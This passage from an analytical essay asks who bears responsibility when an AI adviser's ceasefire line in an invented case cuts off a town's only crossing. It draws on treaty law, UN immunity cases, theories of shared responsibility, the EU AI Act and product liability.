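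The parties have a stronger claim of error in the case described, because the mediator's team ran the AI adviser and neither delegation chose the documents. They may also have had no special reason to doubt the map, unless the mediator told them about the AI. That would have warned them and weakened their claim. Disclosure is still better for the townspeople, because checking the map before the signature would help them more than a legal argument afterward.

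The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 1962, in the Preah Vihear temple case. In the early twentieth century, Siam (now Thailand) had asked French officers to map its border with Cambodia, then under French rule. Their map put the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that this was a mistake, because the treaty set the border along the watershed, and the true watershed put the temple in Thailand. The Court rejected the claim of error, partly because qualified Siamese officials had seen the map and hadn't objected. The officials had relied on outsiders' technical work, much as a delegation might rely on a model's.

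Even a successful claim would do little for the town. Under the Vienna Convention, the state has to notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months. If one of them objects, they have 12 months to settle the dispute before either can begin formal conciliation. A state that learns about the crossing and keeps treating the agreement as valid may lose the right to complain. The claim could also put the whole agreement at risk, because it would be hard to remove the buffer line and keep the rest of the ceasefire. Anything that soldiers had already done in good faith would not become unlawful merely because the treaty was invalid. The parties could reopen the crossing much faster by agreeing to an amendment.

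The Convention has other grounds, each of which could involve an AI adviser:

| Ground | What the state must show | Invented example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud (Article 49) | Another negotiating state deceived it into agreeing | The other delegation plants a false road survey in a shared document collection | The deceived state may reject the treaty or, if they can stand apart, only the affected clauses |
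| Coercion of a negotiator (Article 51) | Someone acted against or threatened its representative in person | A blackmailer threatens to release a fabricated video of her unless she signs | Her consent has no legal effect |
| Coercion of a state (Article 52) | Threats or force in violation of the UN Charter procured the treaty | An invader uses a model to work out which threatened strike will secure a signature | The whole treaty is void |
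| Peremptory norm (Article 53) | The treaty conflicts with a rule that allows no exceptions, such as the ban on genocide | A model drafts a clause that lets troops kill any civilian left in the strip, and both sides sign it | The whole treaty is void |

A nonexistent road in a model's output is not fraud under Article 49, which requires fraudulent conduct by another negotiating state. Dishonesty by a supplier or mediator wouldn't meet that test either. In every row, people deceive, threaten or agree, and their conduct would have the same legal effect without the software, which supports the view that AI changes little. But the closed crossing fits none of these grounds, because nobody lied or made threats, and an overlooked road is not an agreement to violate a peremptory norm.

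### When one side is an armed group

In the original version of the case, one signatory is an armed group, so the Vienna Convention doesn't apply to the agreement. Other international rules might still give the agreement some legal force, but the Special Court for Sierra Leone took a narrow view of that possibility in 2004.

The court was considering the Lomé agreement of July 1999 between the government of Sierra Leone and the rebel Revolutionary United Front (RUF). Article 9 promised a pardon to the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, and to all combatants, and ruled out any official or judicial action against them. In June 2000 President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah wrote to the UN Security Council that the rebels had since resumed their atrocities and abducted more than 500 UN peacekeepers, and he asked for a special court. Two of the men the court later charged, Morris Kallon and Brima Bazzy Kamara, argued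 that the amnesty protected them. Kallon's lawyers pointed out that parliament had ratified the agreement as it would a treaty. Lawyers for another accused man added that six states and several international organisations had signed it.

The Special Court for Sierra Leone held that the Lomé agreement was not a treaty. The RUF was a faction within the state and had no capacity to make treaties, and there was no sign that any other state had recognised it as an entity to have legal relations with. The UN and the other outside signatories were "moral guarantors", who took on no legal obligation. The agreement could bind the two sides under Sierra Leone's own law, but it created no obligation in international law. The amnesty therefore didn't prevent the court from trying people for international crimes (*Summary of Decision on Preliminary Motion Based on Lack of Jurisdiction*, 2004).

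Professor Kooijmans read such agreements differently. Writing about the Lusaka Protocol, the 1994 accord between Angola's government and the rebel movement UNITA, he argued that when a UN representative co-signs a settlement, the rebels commit themselves to the UN as well as to the government. The judges considered his opinion but disagreed, because mediating and sending peacekeepers don't make the UN a party. The Vienna Convention leaves open the possibility of states making binding agreements with "other subjects of international law", so the dispute is about which armed groups qualify.

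If a court followed the Lomé decision in the invented case, the ceasefire would be binding, if at all, under the law of the government fighting the war. A family from the town might have to bring its complaint to that government's courts. The armed group would still have to obey the basic humanitarian rules for civil wars, and its fighters could be guilty of war crimes if they broke those rules, though an honest mistake about a road isn't a war crime. The mediator would have no obligations under the agreement, because she isn't a party to it.

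### What the mediator has to do

The mediator's own duties come mainly from her mandate and the rules of the organisation that appointed her. UN mediators work within the UN Charter and the relevant Security Council and General Assembly resolutions. The United Nations guidance adds practical duties. A mediator should:

- be open with the parties about the laws and norms that guide her work;
- know the applicable international law;
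- hand over to someone else if she can't stay impartial;
- keep the option of suspending the talks or withdrawing from them, for instance if the emerging deal conflicts with international legal obligations.

The guidance makes the state or organisation that offers to mediate first responsible for preparation. It should choose a competent mediator and support her with experts in process design, specialists in the country or region, legal advisers and, where needed, thematic experts. In the invented case, a reviewer could ask whether a ceasefire specialist had looked at the line before the mediator adopted it. If the UN had sent her an AI adviser instead of that specialist, the failure would be the UN's as well as hers.

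The guidance is firmest on amnesties. UN mediators can't endorse amnesties for war crimes, genocide, crimes against humanity or gross human rights abuses, including sexual violence. After civil wars, however, mediators often encourage amnesties for political offences such as treason or rebellion. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD Centre, 2009) notes that mediators who represent the UN or a government may have instructions not to associate themselves with amnesty clauses.

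The Lomé agreement shows how an AI adviser could mislead a mediator. The court accepted that the UN's representative had appended a disclaimer that the amnesty did not cover certain international crimes, but Kallon's lawyers argued that it was unclear when he had done so and whether it was in writing. *Negotiating Peace in Sierra Leone* (2023) gives the usual wording and warns that it is uncertain. A model that searches old agreements for precedents could easily retrieve the amnesty clause without the disclaimer, because the disclaimer isn't part of the clause. If a UN mediator endorsed a deal with a similar clause, she could not defend herself by saying that the model suggested it, since the guidance tells her to know the law herself.

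The closed crossing is less clear-cut. Under the guidance, agreements should be as precise as possible, but a precise line can still be in the wrong place. The townspeople also cannot enforce the guidance. An organisation can use it to judge its mediator, but only if it first decides to look into the matter.

### Responsibility without a court

The main objection to the view that signatories are accountable is that naming the responsible body does not give victims anywhere to take their claims. After the cholera epidemic in Haiti, for example, no court would hear victims' claims against the UN.

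The outbreak began in 2010 in Haiti, which had previously been free of cholera. According to *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti*, an article in a Boston University law journal, epidemiological studies identified a UN peacekeeping base as the most likely source. Plaintiffs in one of the later lawsuits said the outbreak had killed about 9,000 people and injured about 700,000.

Section 2 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the organization immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives it. In return, Section 29 obliges the UN to provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for certain disputes, including private-law claims, so people who can't go to court should have another route. Lawyers for 5,000 victims tried that route in 2011. Two years later the UN's legal office rejected their claims as "not receivable",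 according to *UN accountability and "international jurisdiction"*, a mailing-list post about the case.

The victims then sued in New York. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) recounts that they were refused entry when they tried to deliver the court papers to UN headquarters, so they sent the papers by certified mail and fax. The trial judge dismissed the case in January 2015. Opinio Juris' *SDNY Finds UN Immune in Haiti Cholera Case* (2015) reports that he found the UN had not expressly waived its immunity, and that its alleged failure to offer a settlement procedure didn't remove the need for a waiver.

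On appeal, Judge Cabranes (2016) described the main question as whether the UN must fulfil its Section 29 duty before it can claim immunity under Section 2. Mcfadden (2016) reported in *US appeals court upholds UN immunity from Haiti cholera suit* that the court upheld the immunity. The UN could therefore keep its immunity even if it had never offered the victims the alternative.

Another group of plaintiffs argued instead that the UN's repeated statements that it would accept liability for some kinds of damage by peacekeepers amounted to a waiver of its immunity. In *LaVenture et al v. United Nations et al*, the United States told the court that the UN was absolutely immune and that its officials were immune for their official actions. The appeal ruling, *LaVenture v. United Nations*, also treated the UN's immunity as absolute.

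The families of the 30 people in the invented case would probably have an even harder time than the Haitian claimants, who could trace a disease to a particular base. The families would have to show that a draft line caused the deaths even though both parties had accepted it, and the UN could argue that a political proposal isn't a private-law matter. The mediator would have immunity for her official acts. Foreign courts generally give governments immunity for acts like signing a ceasefire, and the government's own courts might be closed or under its control. The armed group may have no assets that a court could reach. Possibly no court would hear a claim against the UN, the mediator, the government or the armed group.

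### Review outside the courts

Supporters of the view can reply that a court is only one of Bovens's possible forums. Parliaments, commissions of inquiry and the organisations that appoint mediators can all ask for explanations without first proving a breach of international law. Immunity also has a purpose, since the UN would find it hard to mediate if any dissatisfied party could sue it in any country.

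In August 2003, for example, Sierra Leone's government gave its account of the amnesty to the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. In the statement, which Kallon's lawyers quoted in court, the government said that it had resisted international attempts to exclude war crimes from the amnesty, and added, "We did this deliberately." The government did what signatories should do under this view, because it explained a controversial clause to an official body and didn't shift responsibility to its advisers.

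Political pressure eventually had some effect in Haiti too. In December 2016, six years after the cholera outbreak, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians for the UN's role and presented a plan of about $400 million to fight the disease and help those it had affected. Donors contributed only a small part of the money, and no victim could claim compensation as a right. The UN controlled much of the outcome, even though it was the organisation under criticism.

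An inquiry into the closed crossing could be quicker and more independent if the mediator's organisation agreed to it in advance. Investigators could interview the team, find out who had checked the line, publish their findings and recommend that the mediator lose her post. Parliament could question the government's negotiators, but the rebel commander might answer only to his own followers.

The settlement could fill part of the gap. The United Nations guidance recommends strong procedures for resolving disputes at different levels, involving both local and international actors. The parties could set up a commission that accepts complaints from residents, can reopen a road within days and pays compensation from a fund. They would need to agree on this before signing, because afterwards either side could refuse. The commission could question everyone who took part in the negotiations, but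 it could obtain the AI adviser's logs only if somebody had required the supplier to keep them and hand them over.

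## The view that builders and suppliers share responsibility

In the invented case, the mediator and both parties approved a line that none of them had drawn. People they never met had decided which documents the AI adviser would search, how many passages it would fetch for each question, and whether it would warn the user when it found nothing about roads. Supporters of this view think that blaming only the signatories for the results of those decisions is unfair, and also ineffective because the signatories can't fix them.

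The mediator could ask for a list of the documents, but she would need to know the district well to notice that a road survey was missing. She can't inspect the model itself. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports that Charlie Posniak, who works on negotiation tools at Harvard's Belfer Center, told a panel that language models are opaque and can't on their own provide the accountability that high-stakes negotiations need. Robyn Scott, whose company trains public servants, told the same panel that in a survey of 5,000 public servants, only 26% said they understood their own country's ethical frameworks. Buyers like these would find it hard to meet a rule that relies on them to spot a bad tool.

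Sharing responsibility may be more effective than leaving it with users alone. Suppose ten mediation teams license the same tool. If only the users answer for its mistakes, each team has to find out for itself that the collection contains no road surveys, and some will find out too late. The supplier could add the surveys, or a warning, once for all ten. A supplier that faces no consequences for a mistake has less reason to do so, especially if warnings make its product look weaker than a competitor's.

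Human advisers have mostly escaped this sort of blame. Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, recalls that Chinese emperors are said to have had ministers pickled in brine when decisions went wrong, whereas people now commonly assume that advisers bear no responsibility for what officials do with their advice. He criticises three arguments for excusing advisers, based on causation, intention and role. A supplier could use all three by saying that the mediator's decision caused the deaths, that nobody at the company meant any harm, and that the company only provided a tool. Thompson objects that each argument treats one feature of the relationship as the whole test of responsibility. However, his analysis covers only one kind of adviser, and a software company is further from the decision than a counsellor in the room.

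### Many hands

Thompson (1980) wrote about the problem of many hands in government before Bovens, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argues that blaming whoever is at the top, or the group as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility. Like Bovens, he prefers to judge individuals, based on what each person caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, explains how these criteria work when several people fail at once. The ordinary test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a person's act or omission. Suppose the institute left the road survey out of the collection, and the team member had also told the software to ignore anything more than a year old, which would have excluded the survey anyway. Each can truthfully say that the model would have missed the crossing without their mistake. If that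 excused them, nobody would have caused the model to miss the crossing. Thompson therefore asks whether each mistake would have been necessary for the outcome if the other had been absent, and on that test both the institute and the team member caused it.

Under the same approach, ignorance is a poor excuse for a supplier. For Thompson, it is enough that an executive knew this kind of error was probable, even without foreseeing the particular one. Every model developer knows that language models leave things out, even though none could have known about this crossing. Pressure is a better excuse, but more for the mediator than for the supplier. If the fighting was due to resume at dawn, she had few alternatives, while the supplier may have had months to test the tool.

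Thompson also recommends describing the failure as specifically as possible. The question "Who should have checked the collection for roads?" probably has one or two answers, compared with dozens of partial answers to "Who is responsible for 30 deaths?" He accepts that this approach has limits, because the harm can be far greater than what the individuals deserve blame for, even together.

### The responsibility gap

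The idea of a responsibility gap comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which makes responsibility depend on control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building told the lift to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. Matthias concludes that this is a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the lift.

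This argument is awkward for people who want suppliers to share responsibility, because it excuses the manufacturer as well as the operator. It also fits an AI adviser imperfectly. Most language models don't change with each customer's use, so the supplier can test the version it sells. The article makes a more relevant point, that nobody can look inside a neural network to see what information it contains or lacks. But the AI adviser in the invented case was supposed to take its facts from a collection of documents, which people can inspect. Someone at the institute could have checked whether the collection covered the roads in the district, but nobody did, so there was no responsibility gap at that step.

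Matthias also thinks that society can't realistically give up learning machines. That may be true of lifts, but mediators managed without language models until a few years ago and could do so again. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift that learns without properly advertising its dangers. This supports the case against suppliers better than his main argument does.

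### The moral crumple zone

Even when a supplier deserves part of the blame, the public may put all of it on the user. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the nearest human operator of a complex automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that the operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, while the technology keeps its reputation.

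One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had misleading readings and no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but the plant's managers had ignored recurring blockages, and the designers had built a control room that hid what was happening.

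Elish finds a subtler version in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed by that standard. A notice that users of an AI adviser should check everything could have the same effect. The tool would count as working correctly whatever it left out, and every error that got through would count as the user's.

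The mediator is an obvious candidate to become a crumple zone, because journalists know her name and may never learn the supplier's. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, and her counterexample suggests that a slow investigation helps prevent them. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press first reported them almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

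But a mediator usually has more time than a pilot and can reject the proposed line. Elish's concept applies to people with limited control, so it would be a stretch to apply it to a mediator who had a week to consider the advice and could call people about it. It may better fit the team member who prompted the AI overnight and had to produce a memo by morning.

### Assigning duties in advance

One reply to Matthias is that organisations can prevent a responsibility gap by deciding beforehand who must do what. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, calls this "prospective design responsibility". After a failure, investigators separate individual errors from faults in how the organisation works. They then name particular people to watch for and correct those faults. If these overseers neglect the task, it's clear whom to blame next time, even if the harm has many causes.

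Thompson wants the overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but he admits these requirements can conflict, because the best inside knowledge often comes from friends in the organisation. In peace negotiations, an overseer from the institute would understand the software but might not want to upset the customer. An outsider could object more freely but might not notice that someone had removed a folder of maps.

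Thompson takes seriously the objection that when many organisations share responsibility, nobody ends up responsible. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to single out individuals and for blaming, among other things, a "failure of imagination", which implied only that everyone should be more imaginative. He also concedes that his own solution increases the number of people involved. If five organisations worked on a ceasefire line, each could assume that another had checked the roads.

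If an inquiry divides the blame for the 30 deaths into five equal parts, each party bears only a small part and has a decent excuse. Responsibility doesn't shrink in this way when each party has a separate duty. The institute can be fully responsible for failing to check its collection, and the mediator fully responsible for failing to ask who had checked the line.

### Where peace negotiations fall under the EU AI Act

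Someone has to enforce duties of this kind. The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules for suppliers, but they probably don't cover peace negotiations.

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A tool that a defence ministry commissions to plan ceasefire lines for its own delegation would therefore fall outside the Act. If the institute sells the same tool to a mediation charity, the exclusion may not apply, because the purpose is no longer exclusively military. The Act's recitals also bring a military system back into scope when someone uses it for civilian or humanitarian purposes. A buffer zone is a military arrangement partly meant to protect civilians, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the Act to a tool that plans one.

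The Act applies to suppliers that sell in the EU, and to some users elsewhere if the output is used in the EU. A non-European tool that helps negotiators in Abu Dhabi draw a line in Sudan may therefore fall outside it.

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) applies its strictest duties, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, only to "high-risk" systems. The nearest category, in point 8 of Annex III, covers tools that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and tools "used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Mediation is normally a form of alternative dispute resolution, but under Recital 61 the classification depends on whether the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

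The official interpretation of the Act is still unsettled, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026), a practitioner's analysis of the draft, concludes that the high-risk category will usually cover arbitration but not mediation, because a mediated outcome doesn't bind the parties by itself. Tools that the parties and their lawyers use for themselves are also outside the category.

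If that reading holds, almost no AI adviser in peace negotiations is high-risk. The reading could be challenged because a peace agreement binds the parties once they sign it, at least when both are states. But a commercial settlement reached through mediation also binds those who sign it, so the same reasoning would put AI used in most mediation back in the high-risk category.

The distinction has an odd result for border towns. After their war of 1998–2000, Eritrea and Ethiopia submitted their border to a commission in The Hague for a binding decision. An AI system that helped such a commission apply old treaties to a map might well be classed as high-risk today. A system that helped a mediator propose the same border for both governments to sign probably wouldn't be, though a badly placed line could cut off the same road in either case.

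Some institutions want the category to be even narrower. A joint letter on the website of the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) asks the Commission to leave out bodies that only administer mediation and have no power to "determine or influence the merits". That wording wouldn't clearly exempt a peace mediator, who influences the merits whenever she proposes a line.

If the Commission or a court did include peace mediation, the tool's function would matter. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies a system as high-risk if it suggests how precedents apply to the facts of a case, but not if it only searches the evidence or builds a chronology. A model that proposes a buffer line would be closer to the high-risk kind. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, having a person review the output doesn't by itself take a tool out of that category.

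The institute could then have more duties than it expected, because someone who gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the duties of its original provider. The European Commission adds that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the supplier's marketing promotes them. But these duties won't apply before 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned.

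Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. The institute should therefore receive some warning, even if the mediator doesn't.

### Suing the supplier

Product liability would let the families claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, which includes death or injury, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect or causal link if the technology is too complex for claimants to prove it. The supplier can't exclude its liability by contract, or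 reduce it on the grounds that the mediator also made a mistake. A company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer, and this might apply to the institute.

The main difficulty is that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the older directive that the newspaper was not a defective product. A supplier could argue that its buffer line was also just bad advice. The families would reply that the defect was in the software, which should have warned users that it had no road data.

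American courts have made a similar distinction. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after consulting its encyclopedia. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A paragraph advising where to put a buffer line looks more like the encyclopedia than a chart, though a line with coordinates looks more like a chart.

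The families may not get to make that argument. If their town is outside the EU and the tool was never sold there, a European court might have to apply the law of the country at war. The directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it could leave out a free tool from a charity.

### A treaty and the developers' own rules

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, adds little here. It puts duties on states rather than directly on companies, and it excludes national defence. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention might cover a civilian mediator's tool, but it would give the families no claim against the supplier.

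Model developers also set conditions in their usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 policy required customers to get the company's approval before using its models for national security or intelligence purposes, and barred them from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review the output in some high-risk uses, including legal ones, but only when the output went to consumers. A mediation team that buys a specialised tool from an institute would probably not count as a consumer.

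These policies mainly bind the customer. The developer can close an account, but it can also rewrite the policies, and the people of the town can't enforce them. If the mediator skipped a review that a policy required, the developer could cite that policy in its own defence and shift blame to the mediator.

### Who should have checked the crossing

The table below shows a proposed division of duties in the invented case. The last column lists the means of enforcement that exist or will soon exist.

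| Who | Duty | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Tell the institute that the model can omit roads and towns without warning | EU documentation rules for general-purpose models; the contract with the institute |
| Institute that customised the tool | Check the collection for roads and crossings, and show a warning where data is missing | The contract with the mediator's organisation; EU product liability for newer tools, if a court finds a defect |
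| Team member | Compare the line with a current map, and keep any warning in the memo | The organisation's staff rules |
| Mediator | Ask who has checked the line before proposing it | Her mandate and the organisation that appointed her |
| Parties | Ask local officials and commanders about the crossing, and agree on a quick way to move the line | Parliaments and political pressure, but rarely a court |

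Among the suppliers, the institute should probably answer for most of this failure. It chose the documents and knew that mediators would use them to draw lines, while the model developer may not have known that the institute's tool existed. The developer would bear more of the responsibility if it had hidden test results showing that its model often ignored roads.

A specific warning shifts responsibility to the people who receive it. If the institute's software displayed "no road data for this district" and the team member deleted it from the memo, the team member is more to blame than the institute. The same is true of the mediator if she read the warning and proposed the line anyway. A vague notice that AI can make mistakes should shift little responsibility, because it doesn't give anyone anything specific to check. If a delegation runs the software on its own private files, it takes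 over the institute's duty to check them, since the institute can't see what they contain.

Nearly all the duties enforceable today are owed to an employer, a customer or a regulator. The mediator's organisation might recover its licence fee from the institute, and the Commission might fine the model developer for poor documentation, but the families would receive nothing from either. The organisation has the most power to change this before it buys the tool. It could refuse to sign unless the contract names the person at the institute who must check the collection for each district, and gives residents a right to claim compensation if nobody does.

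## Arguments for and against using untested tools during a war

No published study seems to have shown whether any AI adviser shortens wars or prolongs them. Kryshtal (2026), in *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, writes that there is no established practice for checking whether the output of AI models can worsen a conflict. A mediator who has such a tool must decide whether to use it now, while people are dying, or wait for evidence that may take years.

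### The case for waiting

The people who would suffer most from a bad recommendation usually have no say in whether anyone uses the tool. Aid organisations have faced this problem before. Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald (2017), in *Do no harm*, distinguish managing a crisis's existing risks from introducing new ones. A surgeon who performs a standard operation in a tent near the front isn't experimenting, because the extra danger comes from the setting. An agency that tries an unproven method there adds the risks of the method to those of the setting.

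During the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, aid organisations and researchers lobbied for phone companies' call records, and in some places got them, hoping to trace who had infected whom. But Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, and the records give only a phone's approximate location, so they couldn't show transmission. Sandvik and colleagues think the organisations probably broke the law, but consider the diversion of scarce resources a more serious harm. A mediation team could make a similar mistake if it spent its last evening refining prompts about a buffer zone instead of phoning people in the towns along it.

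A tool can do harm whether or not it works. In Kenya, network failures in a fingerprint and iris registration system disrupted food distribution in refugee camps. Even when it worked, the system exposed refugees in the Dadaab camps to new forms of intrusion by matching their data against the data of Kenyan citizens.

Sandvik and colleagues blame much of this on the belief that "something must be done", which focuses attention on the harm of doing nothing. They also criticise the technology industry's advice to "fail fast", because in a crisis the people responsible for a failure are often far from the people it harms. In *Humanitarian experimentation* (2017), an ICRC blog post, the same three researchers argue that calling a project "innovative" rather than "experimental" hides that it is untested and sidesteps the laws on human trials. A mediator who consults a chatbot probably isn't running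 a trial in the legal sense, but a supplier that calls its ceasefire tool a pilot project may face fewer questions about who agreed to take part.

Under the standard in *Do no harm*, the organisation that introduces a tool has to prove that it is safe, and the people affected need a real way to hold the organisation to account. Others add proportionality, but they mean different things by it. Rafael Dean Brown, who worked in Qatar's delegation on the Colombia mediation, applies "necessity and proportionality" to ceasefire monitoring, according to *Peace in the Age of AI* (2026), a webinar report from the Centre for International Law. The Finnish mediation foundation CMI uses the term mainly for resources and promises, in its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking*, to avoid AI where a simpler approach would be more appropriate. On either meaning, phoning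 the town would have been a better way to find the crossing than asking a language model.

CMI seeks informed consent from the people in its dialogues, but a mediator can't ask everyone along a front line to approve her software, and asking could reveal confidential talks. Civilians don't consent to human advisers either, and they suffer just the same if a staff officer draws the line badly. Supporters of waiting can reply that the officer's colleagues can question him and check his record, whereas nobody yet knows how often a particular model misses a crossing. This is a good argument against relying on a new tool alone, but a weaker one against letting an experienced officer use it for a second opinion.

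The harm may also be permanent. Stefan Heumann, co-director of a Berlin think tank, cites the Munich agreement of 1938, which ceded part of Czechoslovakia to Nazi Germany. He says it looked like de-escalation at the time but led to catastrophe (KIOS, *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, an NPR report from 2025). Most failures are less final. *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories* (Quinn and Sharif, 2022) studied comprehensive agreements and found that when fighting resumed between the signatories, most countries returned to peace within a year. Even a year of renewed fighting can kill people and leave others permanently without their homes.

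### The case for using them now

People also die while institutions wait for evidence. In *Conflict trends*, Rustad (2026) counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths, or about 700 a day. (The paper's executive summary puts the total at about 245,000.) With that many conflicts under way, institutions may never have a quiet period in which to finish testing.

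Agreements that people negotiate without AI often fail too. Stowe reports in *International partners boost peace agreement success, Notre Dame study finds* that nearly 4 in 10 peace agreements of the past 50 years failed within five years. The University of Birmingham's *Learning from Failure* reports that a third of conflicts within states recur within five years of a peace accord. Quinn and Sharif find that three in four comprehensive agreements kept the peace, but they count only fighting among the signatories.

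These figures show room for improvement, but an AI adviser might not help, because many agreements fail for reasons that better drafting can't fix. Quinn and Sharif trace many relapses to promises that the parties didn't carry out. Madhav Joshi, who led the research that Stowe describes, followed 578 commitments in Colombia's 2016 accord and found that the parties did better when foreign partners helped with implementation.

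Mark Freeman, who runs the peacebuilding organisation Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), argues for speed. He told NPR that negotiation is often useful only for a short time before bloodshed hardens both sides, and that "the conflict doesn't wait". He prefers quick framework agreements and limited ceasefires, with the details left for later, and thinks AI could make them even quicker.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Quinn and Sharif found that fighting was more likely to resume after short negotiations during which the violence had continued. However, they studied comprehensive agreements, and Freeman recommends smaller ones. *Partial peace deals may facilitate comprehensive accords, offering roadmap for policymakers, practitioners*, from the University of Notre Dame, describes a study of 236 partial and 42 comprehensive agreements and gives Freeman's approach some support. But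 leaving details for later would be dangerous if they included the town's only crossing.

Freeman has called AI "clearly not ready" to advise in conflicts, but points out that people in conflict areas use it anyway, according to IFIT. When his institute's first tests went badly, he said in a press release from IFIT (2025) that advice without context "puts lives at stake". In IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), he and his colleague Justin Kosslyn say that local peacemakers increasingly use these models as frontline advisers, though the announcement gives no figures. This existing use is probably the best argument against simply waiting, because a UN ban on chatbots in its mediation teams wouldn't stop a village elder with a phone from asking one how to approach a militia. Freeman wants suppliers to improve their training and their system prompts,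 the standing instructions that a supplier gives a model.

Martin Wählisch, who led the innovation team in the UN's political department, is more enthusiastic. At the Stockholm session that the University of Birmingham summarised, he predicted that people would create future peace processes together with "intelligent systems", and he wants digital replicas of those processes to test scenarios. But he told the Belfer Center that mediators need to understand AI and watch for the commercial interests of the companies that supply their tools. In *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, Wählisch and Kufus (2025) want AI to analyse what people say and include those who aren't at the talks. They reject using it to speed up the human exchange itself, because they think trust between enemies can't be built faster. Freeman and Wählisch both support AI in peacemaking, but they disagree about whether faster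 talks are a benefit.

Weaker parties might gain the most from AI tools. Suppose a small armed group sends three people to talks where the government has thirty. A language model could search old agreements for them overnight or explain an unfamiliar clause. Andrew Moore, a former American diplomat, notes in Foreign Policy's *How AI Could Revolutionize Diplomacy* that an IBM system has already answered trade negotiators' questions about treaties, work that might otherwise take days. Zia and Waks (2025), in *Rethinking Diplomatic Negotiations in the Age of AI*, worry that rich states will gain more because they have more data, computing power and expertise. Both could be right, since the small delegation might prepare far better than before and still fall further behind an opponent with a custom system. It would also have fewer people to check the model's answers.

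### Counting the lives

An invented example shows what each side of the argument would need to prove. A war kills 100 people a day, and an AI adviser helps to end it ten days sooner, which saves 100 × 10 = 1,000 lives. But the tool may also make the settlement more likely to collapse, and a collapse would cost 30,000 lives. The expected loss is the increase in the risk multiplied by 30,000:

net lives saved = (deaths per day × days saved) − (increase in risk of collapse × deaths in a collapse)

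If the tool raises the risk of collapse by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is 300 lives, and the tool still saves 700 on balance. If it raises the risk by 5 points, the expected loss is 1,500 lives, 500 more than it saves. The break-even point is 1,000 / 30,000, or about 3.3 percentage points, which is one extra collapse for every 30 wars in which negotiators use the tool.

The case for haste is much weaker in a slow war. If only 20 people a day were dying, ending it ten days sooner would save 200 lives, and an increase of 0.7 points would cancel that benefit. The exception is when the tool also makes the settlement more durable, as it might by finding an overlooked crossing. The second term in the formula would then become a gain.

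Nobody has measured the days saved or the change in risk for any AI adviser. IFIT scores the quality of the advice, not how long a war lasts or whether the peace holds. To measure the days saved, researchers would have to know when the war would have ended without the tool. Burrell's *When Will the 2026 Iran War End?* cites Uppsala University data showing that negotiated agreements come after an average of 598 days of fighting. Ten days is less than 2% of that, so a saving that small would be hard to separate from the effects of other events in the war.

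If Wählisch and Kufus are right about trust, saving the ten days could also make a collapse more likely, because the parties might have spent some of that time learning to rely on each other.

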